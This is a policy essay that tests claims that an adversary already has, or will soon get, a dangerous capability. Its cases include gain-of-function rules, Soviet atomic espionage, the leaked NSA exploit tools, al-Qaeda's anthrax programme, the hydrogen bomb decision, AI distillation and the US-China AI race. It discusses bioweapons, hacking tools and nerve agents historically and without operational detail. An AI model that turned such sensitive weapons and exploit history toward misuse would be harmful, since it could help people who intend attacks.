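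The full policy followed on 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making a germ more transmissible, making a vaccine less effective and recreating an extinct germ. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. An independent board must review any research that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

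The policy does not require anyone to ask whether an adversary, or anybody else, already has the capability. A scientist could raise the point in the required analysis of risks and benefits, since the policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms, and repeating information that is already public may do less harm. But the policy sets no standard of evidence for such a claim. Under the export rules, by contrast, a company has to show that foreign buyers can get a comparable product in sufficient quantity. Officials can also request a faster review for work that is "critical to national security" without having to produce evidence about an adversary.

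The policy also drops a useful test from the 2017 guidance it replaces. That guidance allowed funding for the riskiest experiments only if no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The new policy bans some work outright and requires changes to other experiments to keep them within the rules.

Microbiologists have objected to the ban's scope. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer laboratories instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The experts in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) raise the same concern. Their case would be stronger if they named the vaccines or tests that depend on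 the banned experiments and showed that safer work could not produce them. The policy does permit developing essential vaccines and treatments.

The rules restrict publication only lightly. Journals "should consider" special procedures for risky manuscripts. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, says the policy is not meant to impede publishing. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved, although the White House must convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

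Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, and have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own procedures. Federally funded work that might fall under the ban stays suspended until those procedures and the review board exist.

The ban would probably stop NIH from funding Fouchier's experiment today. It might not have stopped the horsepox synthesis, which a private company sponsored at a Canadian university. American institutions that receive federal life-science money must now report such privately funded work every year, but the government is still considering whether to restrict it.

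## Checking whether the claim makes itself true

An adversary's future capabilities depend partly on what we do now. A government that builds a weapon because a rival may soon have one can make the rival more likely to get it. A laboratory that publishes a method because a rival may soon discover it can have the same effect. A claim about an adversary's capability is self-fulfilling when acting on it makes it true, or closer to true.

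Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of getting a capability within five years if we hold back, and a 60 percent chance if we build it first. Building it first would then account for half of the 60 percent. In general, if *p*₀ is the chance when we hold back and *p*₁ is the chance when we build first, the share we cause is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate what share of lung cancer among smokers is due to smoking.

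The 60 percent chance that a rival will have the capability can't be a reason for us to build it, because the chance is that high only if we build. Suppose that a rival with the capability would do 100 points of damage, and that having it ourselves would cut the damage to 60. If we treat the 60 percent chance as fixed, building seems to lower the expected damage from 60 points to 36. But if we hold back, the chance is only 30 percent, so the expected damage is 30 points. With these chances, building is the better choice only if it cuts the damage by more than half.

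Once we have acted, we can see whether the rival got the capability, but we have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and our share depends heavily on that estimate. For example, if the rival has a 60 percent chance of getting the capability when we act, our share is 83 percent when its chance without our action would have been 10 percent, and 17 percent when it would have been 50 percent.

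The date in the claim also matters. If our work brings a rival's first bomb forward from 1951 to 1949, the rival has a bomb in 1950 only because of our work, but it would have had one by 1952 anyway.

### Atomic espionage

Acting on a claim about one adversary can help another. The fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but it prompted the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union stole secrets from that project.

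The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb that Klaus Fuchs had described. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying.

The best evidence for those dates is a bomb that the Soviets designed themselves and tested in September 1951. It was lighter and more powerful than the copy. It is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without espionage, because what the designers learned from building the copy may have sped them up, but they might also have finished sooner if they had not had to build the copy first.

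Theft saved the Soviets less time if their progress was limited by the shortage of uranium. They had to find ore and build reactors regardless of what they stole, and they did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949. But stolen reports helped them choose methods for making the plutonium, so it is hard to separate the effect of the theft from that of the shortage.

The American project also helped the Soviets by showing that an atomic bomb would work, which secrecy could not have hidden once the United States bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, in August 1945, Stalin ordered a full-scale effort to build one.

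### EternalBlue and the Trenchant sales

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool called EternalBlue that broke into Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft did not know about. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Attackers used tools from the leak in WannaCry, which spread around the world that May, and in NotPetya in June. Both attacks did billions of dollars of damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

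Based on RAND's figures, outsiders had about a 6 percent chance of finding a given flaw within a year. The leak raised that chance to 100 percent for this flaw, so by the measure above, it accounted for about 94 percent of the probability that they had it. If the true rate was 25 percent a year, the leak's share was still 75 percent. The repair complicates this estimate because some skilled attackers might have used it to work out a similar attack by the summer without the leak. Less skilled attackers would have had to wait for someone to share one.

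Two years later, the security company Symantec found that another group had used some of the NSA's tools before the leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that this espionage group, which CBS News links to China, was using a version of DoublePulsar by 31 March 2016. DoublePulsar is an NSA back door, a program that lets an intruder return to a computer. The group installed it with its own tool rather than EternalBlue. That tool relied on two flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Two of the leaked NSA tools also used one of these flaws.

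Symantec does not know how Buckeye got DoublePulsar. It suggests that the group may have rebuilt the program from network traffic captured during an NSA attack, and considers a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider less likely. Buckeye's version worked on newer releases of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers may have added. Buckeye never used the NSA's program for managing its tools, so the group probably had only a few of those tools.

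If Buckeye did rebuild DoublePulsar from captured traffic, then "the adversary already has it" was true in 2016 because the NSA had used the tool. It would still have been a poor excuse for publishing the tools, because Buckeye used them to spy on a small number of organisations, and the worldwide attacks began only after the leak.

Insiders can also sell such tools. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026. The contractor was meant to sell these tools only to the US government and selected allies. The broker also agreed to pay for continuing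 support, so it may have received know-how as well as code. The US Treasury said Operation Zero then sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

Press reports identify the contractor as Trenchant, a division of L3Harris. Two former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had also built at least part of Coruna, a set of iPhone hacking tools that exploit 23 flaws. According to TechCrunch's account, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, a government customer of an unnamed surveillance company used Coruna first, then Russian spies used it against Ukrainians, and finally Chinese criminals used it to steal money. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) suggests that a Trenchant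 employee sold Coruna to the Russian government, but this is speculation, because nobody has publicly established how it leaked.

Coruna also shows why an assessor should work out the share separately for each adversary. A researcher who examined the toolkit said it took millions of dollars to develop. Russian intelligence might have built or bought something similar anyway, but thieves probably would not have. Almost all of the thieves' capability therefore came from whoever built Coruna and lost control of it.

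### The al-Qaeda memo of 1999

A warning can give an adversary an idea. In 2001 an American journalist in Kabul bought two computers that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that they had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy the weapons were to make. The two men started a chemical and biological programme the next month, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

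He didn't say in the message which warnings he meant. One may have come from William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

There is also evidence that al-Qaeda did not need the warnings. George Tenet, who was CIA director at the time, wrote that the group became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack in 1995. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Both accounts are compatible with al-Zawahiri's message, because the group may already have wanted such weapons and learned from American officials that germs were an option. The message is better evidence than a memoir of where the idea of using germs came from, since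 al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit the enemy with it.

The programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and achieved little. Its first microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, reported that he had failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was still working in Kandahar when American forces invaded in 2001. Harmouch writes that the two men did obtain anthrax strains. A presidential commission cited similar reports in 2005 but questioned their reliability.

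Suppose, using invented figures, that American warnings raised the chance that al-Qaeda would try to make a germ weapon from 20 to 60 percent, and that any attempt had a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that it would get a weapon would then have risen from 0.4 to 1.2 percent. The warnings would account for two-thirds of that 1.2 percent but would have added only 0.8 percentage points, so an assessor should report the increase as well as the share. Officials also had to weigh any such increase against the benefits of warning people, such as support for vaccines.

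Silence can attract attention too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### The Soviet missile build-up

The missile gap did not exist in 1961, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The American total reached 1,054 by 1967 and stayed there, while the Soviets had about 1,500 by 1972. If the American build-up provoked the Soviet one, the claim that the Soviets were ahead helped make itself true.

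Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had overseen the American build-up, came close to saying so in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said the United States had built more than it needed because it was uncertain about Soviet plans, and that this must have affected what the Soviets did next. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports this view, because it showed Soviet leaders how weak their position was. The following March they approved a small, cheap missile, the UR-100, and later deployed hundreds of them.

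Other evidence suggests that much of the build-up would have happened anyway. The Soviets began work on their second ICBM, the R-16, in 1956 and set up a separate missile service in 1959, before President Kennedy took office. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, showed that American forecasters repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile numbers during the 1960s, while American spending on such weapons was falling. This does not fit the idea that the two sides drove each other to build more by exaggerating the threat. In a history written for the Pentagon, Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe (1981) found that neither country had built its forces simply in response to the other, and that domestic politics and the interests of the armed services and weapons designers also mattered.

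Critics of McNamara's view also point out that the Soviets kept building after the Americans had stopped. But the United States went on to fit its missiles with several warheads each, which weakens this argument because the Soviets still had something to react to. None of this evidence shows what the Soviets would have built if the Americans had stopped at 300 missiles.

The American share probably depends on the size of the Soviet force. Suppose the Soviets had a 95 percent chance of building at least 200 ICBMs by 1970 if the Americans held back, and a 99 percent chance otherwise. The American share would be only 4 percent. For a force of 1,500 it could be much larger, but there is no good basis for estimating it.

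### Copying in AI

AI companies often help their rivals by publishing. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

A company can also help its rivals even if it explains little. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. But DeepSeek had published the training algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working in this direction. The release of o1 may have persuaded it to work faster.

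In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson repeat the accusation but quote no reply from the companies.

In material published with their 2025 Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier accusation that the company had copied OpenAI. They said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model had trained on web pages, which may contain text written by other AI models. That could explain why DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Because the web contains so much of ChatGPT's writing, V3's mistake is only weak evidence of deliberate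 copying.

Thousands of fraudulent accounts are much harder to explain innocently, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying improved their models. To estimate that, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the copied outputs and one without, and compare them.

American companies copy too. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods after R1 appeared. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to use, and nobody disputes that they came from Llama.

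Some technologies are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, large investments and tacit knowledge. An AI company's lead in computing power may therefore last longer than its lead in methods, which a rival can learn from a paper or by hiring a researcher.

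### Feigned capability

An adversary may also pretend to have a capability, as Khrushchev did when he boasted of mass-producing missiles. The United States planned its own deception in the 1980s, while testing an interceptor meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Congressional investigators reported in 1994 that the Pentagon had prepared to blow up the target if the interceptor passed close to it, so that Soviet observers would think the interceptor had hit it. In the early tests the interceptor missed by too much for the deception to work. Officials dropped the plan before a successful test in June 1984. The investigators found no sign of a staged explosion in that test, though the Army had made the target easier to detect.

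Missy Cummings warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI advances are easy to fake. A faked capability can become real if another country believes the bluff and manages to build the capability itself, because the adversary who was bluffing can then steal or copy it.

Even if an adversary's result is genuine, its account of how it got the result may be false. Anyone can check a mathematical proof or run a piece of attack code, but doing so doesn't show how much human help an AI model had or how many attempts failed. Outsiders can test the adversary's account by giving the model new problems and watching it work. If the adversary refuses, that is only weak evidence of a bluff, because a country with a real secret weapon would probably refuse too.

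### Evidence of what caused what

The order of events is usually the easiest evidence to get, and it is better for ruling out a cause than for proving one. Buckeye was using DoublePulsar in March 2016, so it can't have got the program from the April 2017 leak. That doesn't show that Buckeye developed it independently, because the NSA could have been using it even earlier. When an adversary succeeds soon after we do, it may have copied us, or both sides may have built on the same earlier research.

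The adversary's own records can show why it acted. The most useful are private and were written before anyone knew the outcome, like al-Zawahiri's message. But officials who want money may cite a foreign threat they do not believe in, as Yuri Ovchinnikov apparently did to win support for Soviet genetics. An assessor should therefore look for signs that the threat changed a decision, such as the leadership approving a budget it had refused before it learned of our programme.

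Copied components are the strongest evidence of where a capability came from, especially if they include arbitrary details or mistakes. Two engineers may independently reach the same good solution to a problem, but they are unlikely to make the same arbitrary mistake. Map publishers have long added invented streets to their maps to catch copiers. AI companies could put similar markers in their models' answers, though a marker that spreads across the web could turn up in an innocent company's model.

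Even proof of copying does not show that the adversary would have failed without it. The Soviets copied the American bomb in 1949 and tested their own design two years later. When several rivals are working on the same problem, an assessor can compare those who had access to our work with those who did not. If both groups started with similar skill and money and succeeded at about the same time, our work probably made little difference.

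## Choosing a response once the claim is accepted

Even if the adversary claim has passed every test so far, the matching version of the argument still needs its second premise, that we can remove our disadvantage only by having the capability too. To judge that premise, an assessor has to compare matching with the alternatives.

### Alternatives to matching

| Response | What makes it work | When matching is better |
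|---|---|---|
| Deter with existing weapons | The adversary expects a reply it could not bear | A first strike could destroy those weapons, or the adversary doubts they would get through |
| Defend | Repairs, vaccines or shelters prevent most of the harm | No defence works well, and only a reply in kind would deter an attack |
| Develop without deploying | We could field the capability soon after a warning | The adversary could win before we fielded it |
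| Delay the adversary | It still lacks some material, machine or skill | It has all it needs, or would recover quickly |
| Negotiate | Each side would notice cheating in time to respond | Cheating would be invisible, or decisive before anyone could respond |

Matching an adversary's capability deters the adversary only if it has something to lose and expects its victim to know who attacked. A hospital can't deter a ransomware crew by owning ransomware, so against criminals the choice is usually between defence and delay.

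Trying to delay an adversary can backfire. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei, mainly deuterium. Deuterium is cheap, so designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. On 23 September that year, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, soon proposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super".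 The physicist Edward Teller had wanted one for years. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, some scientists at Los Alamos feared that the Soviets were already working on it.

The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), led by Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon, although they thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. They also recommended looking into faster production of bomb material and developing more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

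Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the Super, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They answered the argument that the Soviets might build one by saying that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" in reprisal if the Soviets ever used the weapon. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

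The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed asking other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and they too considered atomic bombs adequate for retaliation.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about reprisals. The majority expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. This fits the usual rule that the area grows as the two-thirds power of the energy, since 100^(2/3) is about 22 and 1,000^(2/3) is 100. A country that can deliver 100 atomic bombs can therefore devastate about as much land as it could with one Super of the largest size, but it needs many more aircraft, and some will not get through.

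In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told Truman that the commissioners had split three to two against the Super. All five agreed that the Soviets could probably build it in about the same time as the Americans, that the United States could detect the first Soviet test, and that by 1956 the Super might not greatly increase the area American bombs could destroy. Lilienthal, the chairman, thought the programme would undermine American efforts for peace and add nothing to the country's strength. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to go ahead.

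In his November 1949 *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss argued that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". This rule already treats lacking any weapon that an enemy may have as an unacceptable disadvantage, so the second premise needs no separate defence. Strauss added that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds, and that the Soviets would not believe an American promise to do so. He also warned that if the United States made such a promise and later reversed it, the change might look like a sign of hostile intent.

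The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), who headed the armed services, said it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviets to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They also used the defence version, arguing that the country could not plan its defences without knowing whether the bomb was feasible. They expected hydrogen bombs to use scarce ore more efficiently than atomic bombs, and thought they might deter war. But they didn't explain why atomic bombs would fail to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

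On 31 January 1950 Truman met Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson for seven minutes. According to McGeorge Bundy's 1982 account in The New York Review of Books, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." The account comes from Acheson's assistant, Gordon Arneson, who was probably repeating what Acheson had told him. In a 1989 interview for the Truman Library, Arneson recalled that he, Acheson and their two colleagues at the State Department had also felt there was no real choice, because if the United States didn't build the bomb, the Russians certainly would.

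They were right about the Russians. By June 1948 the Soviet government had assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, to help study a hydrogen bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. The Russian weapons physicist Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction*, judges that the Soviets had caught up with the Americans by 1955. In a shorter article, Goncharov traces the Soviet idea to a September 1945 memo and writes that espionage helped but many of the important ideas were independent.

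Truman got the right answer to his question, but that answer established only the first premise. The advisory committee had allowed for a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still thought the United States could do without one. The weakest part of its case was its hope of setting an example. Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer and his fellow committee member James Conant but could not see why the Soviets would follow, and Bundy finds that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason. The committee also argued that atomic bombs were enough. That argument did not depend on Soviet restraint, and Truman's question did not test it.

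Truman also never considered some of the other responses. Bundy argues that the United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Nobody could trust a design without a test, and outsiders could detect a large test from a distance, so the ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, whom the Soviets had always refused. Theoretical work could have continued. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea, but no one developed it or put it to the President. This was partly because secrecy kept the debate to a few people and Truman wanted to decide before the public joined in. Bundy admits that Stalin might have refused. The United States would still have lost little by making the offer, since its first full test was nearly three years away.

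Developing the bomb without deploying it got slightly more attention. According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the paper Truman approved that day called for considering whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow. But as a concession to Johnson, Acheson had already removed a paragraph that expressly left the decision on development for later. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. The advisory committee had said that only a test could show whether the bomb would work, and a country that has built and tested a weapon has done much of the work of acquiring it.

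### York's estimate of what waiting would have cost

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the Americans would have started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953. The bomb in that test got part of its energy from fusion but was no more powerful than the biggest atomic bombs.

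| Test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton atomic bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American hydrogen bomb of several megatons | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
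| First Soviet hydrogen bomb of several megatons | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

The actual American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the 10-megaton test called Mike. A programme of about the same length starting in August 1953 would have ended in spring 1956. York thinks this later programme might have gone faster, because the Americans would have had better computers and the results of smaller fusion experiments. In the worst case, they would have tested a hydrogen bomb anywhere from two months before the Soviets to five months after them.

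York considers a later Soviet test more likely, because the Soviets learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and the fallout from Mike may have given them clues to that design. He also thinks there was a chance, well below one half, that the two countries would have avoided the weapon altogether.

Strauss held that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. The sizes of the two arsenals make this hard to believe. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2010* (Norris and Kristensen, 2010) estimates that the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200. Some of the American weapons were hydrogen bombs, which the country would have lacked if it had waited. But by the two-thirds rule, seven 500-kiloton atomic bombs would devastate about as much land as one hydrogen bomb with Mike's yield.

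A better objection is that the Americans in York's scenario get an early warning, because the Soviets happened to test an intermediate bomb in August 1953. If the Soviets had gone straight to a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, an American programme that started then and took 33 months would have finished in August 1958. For almost three years the United States would have had to rely on atomic bombs to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether atomic bombs would have been enough, and the Joint Chiefs thought they would not.

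York may also be too confident that the Americans would have found the design on time. Goncharov writes that they discovered much of the principle while preparing a fusion experiment for 1951, which York describes as a response to the first Soviet atomic test. Without a hydrogen bomb programme, that experiment might not have happened. But the decisive idea came from Stanislaw Ulam, who was trying to design a two-stage atomic bomb, and the committee wanted work on atomic bombs to continue.

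The evidence that Mike's fallout helped the Soviets is weak. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the fallout, but a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain. If the Soviets learned little from Mike, their first full test would probably have come at about the same time without it, as in York's worst case.

Bundy finds York persuasive "technically, but not politically". He thinks no president could have renounced the weapon, watched the Soviets appear to achieve a breakthrough, and escaped severe political damage. Truman could have reduced that risk by delaying the decision instead of renouncing the bomb for good. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who voted against the bomb, had recommended an early review if new talks failed, and pointed out that a decision to hold back is easier to reverse than one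 to go ahead at full speed.

York had hindsight, but Truman already knew the main facts in favour of waiting. The commissioners had told him that the Soviets would probably need about as long as the Americans and that a first Soviet test would be noticed. The military case for the second premise was weak in 1950.

### German nerve agents

Believing that an adversary has a weapon can also be a reason not to use one's own. Chemists at the German company IG Farben discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936, and Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the Second World War. The Allies had large stocks of older gases but no nerve agents.

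In May 1943 Hitler discussed gas warfare with Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director who oversaw the production of tabun. As Jonathan Tucker recounts in *War of Nerves* (2006), Ambros warned that the Allies could make more mustard gas than Germany. When Hitler replied that only Germany had tabun, Ambros said the Allies probably knew of it too, because related research had appeared in journals and patents. Ambros was wrong, but Germany never used its nerve agents in battle.

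This account comes from Ambros, who faced trial after the war and had reason to present himself as a restraining influence. Hitler had other reasons to hold back. Churchill had threatened in 1942 to gas German cities if Germany used gas, and by 1943 Allied bombers could have carried out the threat with mustard gas alone. The belief that the Allies also had tabun therefore strengthened an existing deterrent.

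Suppose a leader would gain 10 points from using a weapon if the enemy could not reply, and lose 40 if it could (these figures are invented). He should hold back if the chance that the enemy can reply is above 20 percent, so even a doubtful report that it can may be enough to restrain him. Germany kept making tabun, though, so its belief that the enemy could reply discouraged use but not production.

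### When defence requires building the thing

To test the defence version, an assessor should ask what the defenders need to learn, and then look for the least dangerous way for them to learn it.

A simulation is enough if it shares the property that matters. Engineers who want to know how anthrax spores would drift through a building can release harmless spores of a similar size. But harmless spores can't show whether a vaccine protects people against anthrax.

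A small sample may be enough to answer that sort of question. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these weapons but lets each country keep up to one tonne of nerve agents and similar chemicals for medicine, research and protection. That is plenty for testing gas masks and antidotes, but less than a ten-thousandth of the tabun that Germany made. Similarly, Britain could test its radar against metal foil over its own territory without dropping any on Hamburg.

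Sometimes defenders need the capability itself, such as an AI model that finds software flaws, and neither a simulation nor a sample can replace it. The choice is then about who gets access. The main test of limited access so far is Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview. Aisle's results with cheap models suggest that defenders could have found some of the same flaws without Mythos Preview, but probably with more work for human reviewers.

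Anthropic found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. Carlini and colleagues reported that by the April announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, almost all still unrepaired. The delay was partly deliberate, because human experts checked each serious report before it went out so that maintainers would not be overwhelmed by bad ones. The checks seem to have worked well, since the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reviewed reports.

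By November the number of repairs was still small. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of the total had been fixed. The ledger may omit repairs that companies made privately to their own products, and some reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

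If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while almost all of them were still open, so these figures don't show that limiting access was a mistake. But they do weaken the claim that a few months of limited access were enough to make the most important software safe. Maintainers fixed roughly 30 of the listed flaws a month, and at that rate the rest would take more than 13 years. Carlini and colleagues expect that the improvements that make a model better at attacking software will also make it better at writing repairs, which could speed up the work. Maintainers will still have to check those repairs and users will still have to install them, so paying for more maintainers may now protect more people than finding more flaws.

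## Applying the tests to the AI race with China

The most important adversary claim in AI policy today is that the United States must not slow down, because China will build the most powerful AI anyway. This is the urgency version of the argument, but politicians usually don't say when China would build this AI or what it would be. To test the claim fairly, an assessor first has to assemble a fuller version from what the people who rely on it have said.

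### The claim and its premises

The Trump administration made its version of the argument in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described a race for global dominance in AI and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told the armed services to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. In September, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

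AI companies have made a more detailed case. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, said in Senate testimony that American military, economic and scientific leadership may depend on winning at the frontier of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down. He thought no one could talk them out of it, because AI was too valuable to them and a ban would be too hard to enforce.

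Together these statements give an argument with five premises:

1. China is close enough to overtake the United States.
2. China is trying to build the same thing.
3. China would not slow down if the United States did.
4. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage.
5. Hurrying does not add more danger than the advantage is worth.
6. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

Only the first three premises are about China.

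### How close China is

By 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were two to seven months behind the best closed ones. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026) put China's lag at several months or more.

China is much further behind in computing power. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese chipmakers supplied about 41 percent of China's AI chips that year, but American-led export controls stop them from buying the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chhabra told the Senate that computing power was the only important resource in which China meaningfully lagged.

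Anthropic says Chinese companies have kept up by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and copying American models on a large scale. If that is right, China would not build the most powerful AI "anyway", because a company that learns from the outputs of American models would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly, and would need another method to overtake them. Chan thinks copying explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations that American researchers recognise. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow China somewhat, but nobody has measured how much.

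Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China tries to stay close behind the leader without trying to be first. On this account, China expects catching up in chip production to take about ten years. Until then, it accepts a lag in AI models and tries to keep it to a year or two.

American export controls may be making the first premise truer. Chan says the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but also pushed China into a national effort, which he compares to the Manhattan Project, to make its own chips. If the effort succeeds, China will overcome its main handicap, partly because of the controls.

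In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls China the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States". This ranks China above other possible rivals but doesn't mean it is likely to succeed. There is strong evidence that China is close, but much weaker evidence that it is about to take the lead.

### What China is aiming for

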